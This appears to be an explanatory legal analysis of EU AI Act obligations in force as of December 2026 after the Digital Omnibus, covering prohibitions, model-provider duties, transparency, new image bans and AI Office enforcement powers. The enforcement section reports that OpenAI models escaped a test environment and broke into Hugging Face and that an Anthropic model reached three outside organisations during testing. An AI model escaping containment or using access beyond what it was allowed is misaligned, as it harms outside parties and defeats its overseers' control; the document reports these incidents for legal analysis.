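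The two data protection bodies took a position between the Commission and the campaigners. They supported simpler rules in principle and welcomed some of the new support for innovation, but opposed changes that would make companies less accountable. Their objections to the literacy and registration proposals therefore don't seem to come from general hostility to reform, and the legislators partly accepted both objections. They had less success in asking the legislators to keep the delay as short as possible.

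"Deregulation" fairly describes parts of the reform, including the softer AI literacy duty, the shorter registration entry and the lower fines. It only partly describes the change for machinery, but would fit fully if the replacement rules were never adopted. The EU institutions' promise that protection would not be reduced is hardest to defend on literacy, because they explain in the preamble that a stringent duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every company.

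The literacy change weakened a duty companies already had, since Article 4 had applied for almost eighteen months when the softer version replaced it. It is therefore an overstatement to say that the reform rolled back nothing companies already had to do. Even the subtitle of the rights groups' analysis, which describes a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply", leaves out this change.

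## Duties that still apply and duties that were added

A company that stopped complying with the AI Act because it believed the Digital Omnibus had removed its obligations could already face large fines. By early December 2026, the Act's prohibitions, transparency duties, duties on general-purpose models and softened AI literacy duty all applied. The Omnibus also added two prohibitions and gave the AI Office more power over AI systems, which makes the Act stricter for some companies than it was before.

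### The original prohibitions

Eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission's guide lists social scoring, face scraping, emotion recognition at work or school, harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, predicting individual crimes, using biometric data to infer protected characteristics, and live facial recognition by police in public places. Some have exceptions. Under strict conditions, for example, police may use live facial recognition to look for a missing person.

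The amending regulation did not change any of the AI Act's eight prohibitions, which apply to old systems as well as new ones. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a reference edition of the law.

The prohibitions also limit what companies can do during the high-risk delay. An employer can use a CV-screening tool today without meeting the high-risk duties, but it cannot use a tool that infers candidates' emotions from their faces in video interviews. That ban covers workplaces, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace.

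### General-purpose AI models

Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, summarise the training content, adopt a copyright policy and give technical information to companies that build systems on the models.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce large-scale risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

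The amending regulation changed none of these duties, but it changed the status of codes of practice, which are voluntary documents that providers can follow to show compliance. The Commission can no longer give a code general validity across the EU through a formal legal act, but it must publish its view of whether the code is adequate. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission considers adequate.

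Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The original Act already included this grace period, so the omnibus did not introduce it.

### Transparency duties and the one delay

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, as originally planned. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems must tell the people exposed to them.

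Legislators delayed only the marking duty, and only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. Providers of those systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission had proposed a six-month delay, which Parliament and the Council cut to four months. They explained in the preamble that providers needed time to adapt without disrupting the market.

A generator launched in September 2026 had to mark its output from the first day, while one launched in March 2025 had until 2 December 2026 to start. Both must now do so. The exemption for older high-risk systems, by contrast, can last indefinitely if their design stays the same. Images that the older generators produced during the four-month delay may carry no mark, and those generators presumably included most of the popular ones.

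### Two new prohibitions

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed either ban. It counts them as a single prohibition in its guide, but the regulation defines them separately.

The ban on intimate material covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It does not cover cartoonish depictions, pictures of people who do not exist, or edits that expose no more than the original did, such as changing a photo's background.

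The ban on child sexual abuse material uses the definition in a 2011 EU directive and has no exception for consent. It allows legitimate work, such as police investigations and tests of whether a system can produce the material.

Both bans apply the same tests. A provider breaks the law by putting a system on the market or into service if either of these is true:

- Producing the banned material is the system's intended purpose, as with a "nudifier" app.
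- The system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

A provider breaches the ban if its general image generator has no filters and will undress the person in any uploaded photo when a user types a simple request, even if the provider sells the tool for advertising. It could comply by training the model to refuse such requests, filtering the output and acting on reports of abuse. These safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce the chance of them.

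Open-source systems are harder to judge, because anyone who downloads one may be able to remove its filters. Much will depend on whether regulators treat removing them as a "significant technical modification". The legislators say in the preamble that how a provider releases a system affects which corrective measures are reasonable, but they set no clear line.

Whether a deployer breaches the ban depends on the purpose of use. An advertising agency that makes product pictures with the unfiltered generator does not breach it, even if an intimate image appears by accident, but a website operator that uses the generator to make fake nude images of celebrities does. People who use a system purely for private purposes have no deployer duties under the Act, so the ban on use does not seem to apply to them, although criminal law may.

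The omnibus's new bans effectively require providers of general image generators to build safeguards. Breaching this duty carries the same maximum fine as breaching the original prohibitions.

### The AI Office's powers over AI systems

The original Act already let the AI Office supervise an AI system when the same company had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising these systems, as well as systems whose model was developed by another company in the same group. It also makes the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

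ChatGPT falls under both headings because it runs on OpenAI's own models and the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). National authorities still supervise most other systems, most deployers, and some sensitive systems built on a company's own model, such as AI in medical devices, critical infrastructure and courts.

Articles 75a to 75d set out what the AI Office can do to the companies it supervises:

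- *Inspections.* Officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They need a judge's approval where national law requires it. They can also order a company to give them access to its AI system and to preserve documents.
- *Binding commitments.* A company under investigation can offer to change its conduct. If the AI Office accepts, the promise becomes legally binding, and the AI Office can reopen the case if the company breaks it.
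- *Fines.* The maximum fines are the same as those that national authorities can impose.
- *Periodic penalties.* A company that refuses to cooperate or comply can owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. With an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that would be up to €500,000 a day.

The AI Office can fine companies for breaching any provision that applies to them, including those missing from the Act's general list of fines, such as the AI literacy duty. So although the reform softened that duty for everyone, it seems to have exposed some large AI companies to an EU-level fine for ignoring it.

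The amending regulation added another fine, which will matter once the high-risk duties start. If a customer turns a supplier's general system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a chatbot to rank job applicants, the supplier must help the customer comply unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. The original Act contained this duty but did not include it in the list of fines.

How much the AI Office can do with these powers depends on its staff. Uuk cites a New York Times report that the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. The legislators required "adequate resources" for the office but left the amount to the EU's budget procedure. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the EPP, has already complained that enforcement of the Act falls short of what he would like.

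### Enforcement against model providers

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models come from a separate part of the original Act and took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its access to the EU market, The Next Web reported that month. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers' duties already applied during the previous year, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them.

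The Commission has started using these powers by requesting information, and it may soon open its first formal investigations. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

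Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

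Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped during development. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once an escaped model affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising the Euronews story, reports both views.

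The official's argument is hard to reconcile with the text, because the exemption depends on whether a company has released a model, and harming someone in the EU is not the same as releasing a model there. The Commission has better arguments. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also gives little protection if the model was already on the market at the time.

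According to OpenAI, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that the company used only internally, which complicates the Commission's case. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. The original preamble gives this view some support, because it exempts models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

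The EU courts may have to decide. The exemption dates from 2024 and the omnibus did not change it, so the omnibus would not be the cause if the Commission lost.

### Example: a firm with three AI systems

Suppose a firm built a customer chatbot on another company's language model. It also sells an image generator, launched in 2025 and built on someone else's model, and screens job applicants with a tool it bought and started using in 2026.

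| System | Duties in December 2026 | Duties still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Customer chatbot | Tell customers that they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious; mark the text it generates | None scheduled |
| Image generator | Mark the images; have adequate safeguards against intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None scheduled |
| Hiring tool | Avoid prohibited practices, such as reading candidates' emotions | Follow the supplier's instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the tool, but only if its design changes significantly on or after 2 December 2027 |

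The firm must also support the AI literacy of staff who work with any of the three systems. National authorities would normally supervise the firm because it did not develop the underlying models.

If the firm had trained the image model itself and the model was general-purpose, the firm would also have the duties of a model provider. Those duties would apply now if it had released the model in October 2025, but only from 2 August 2027 if it had released the model in March 2025. The AI Office would supervise both the model and the generator.

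It is less clear whether a rejected applicant can demand an explanation. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk Annex III systems, and it is not in the postponed sections. But the test for high-risk status does not apply until December 2027, so the applicant probably cannot use that right yet. If the tool's design never changes significantly, the right may never apply to it. Data protection law already gives applicants some rights when a company makes a decision entirely by automated means.
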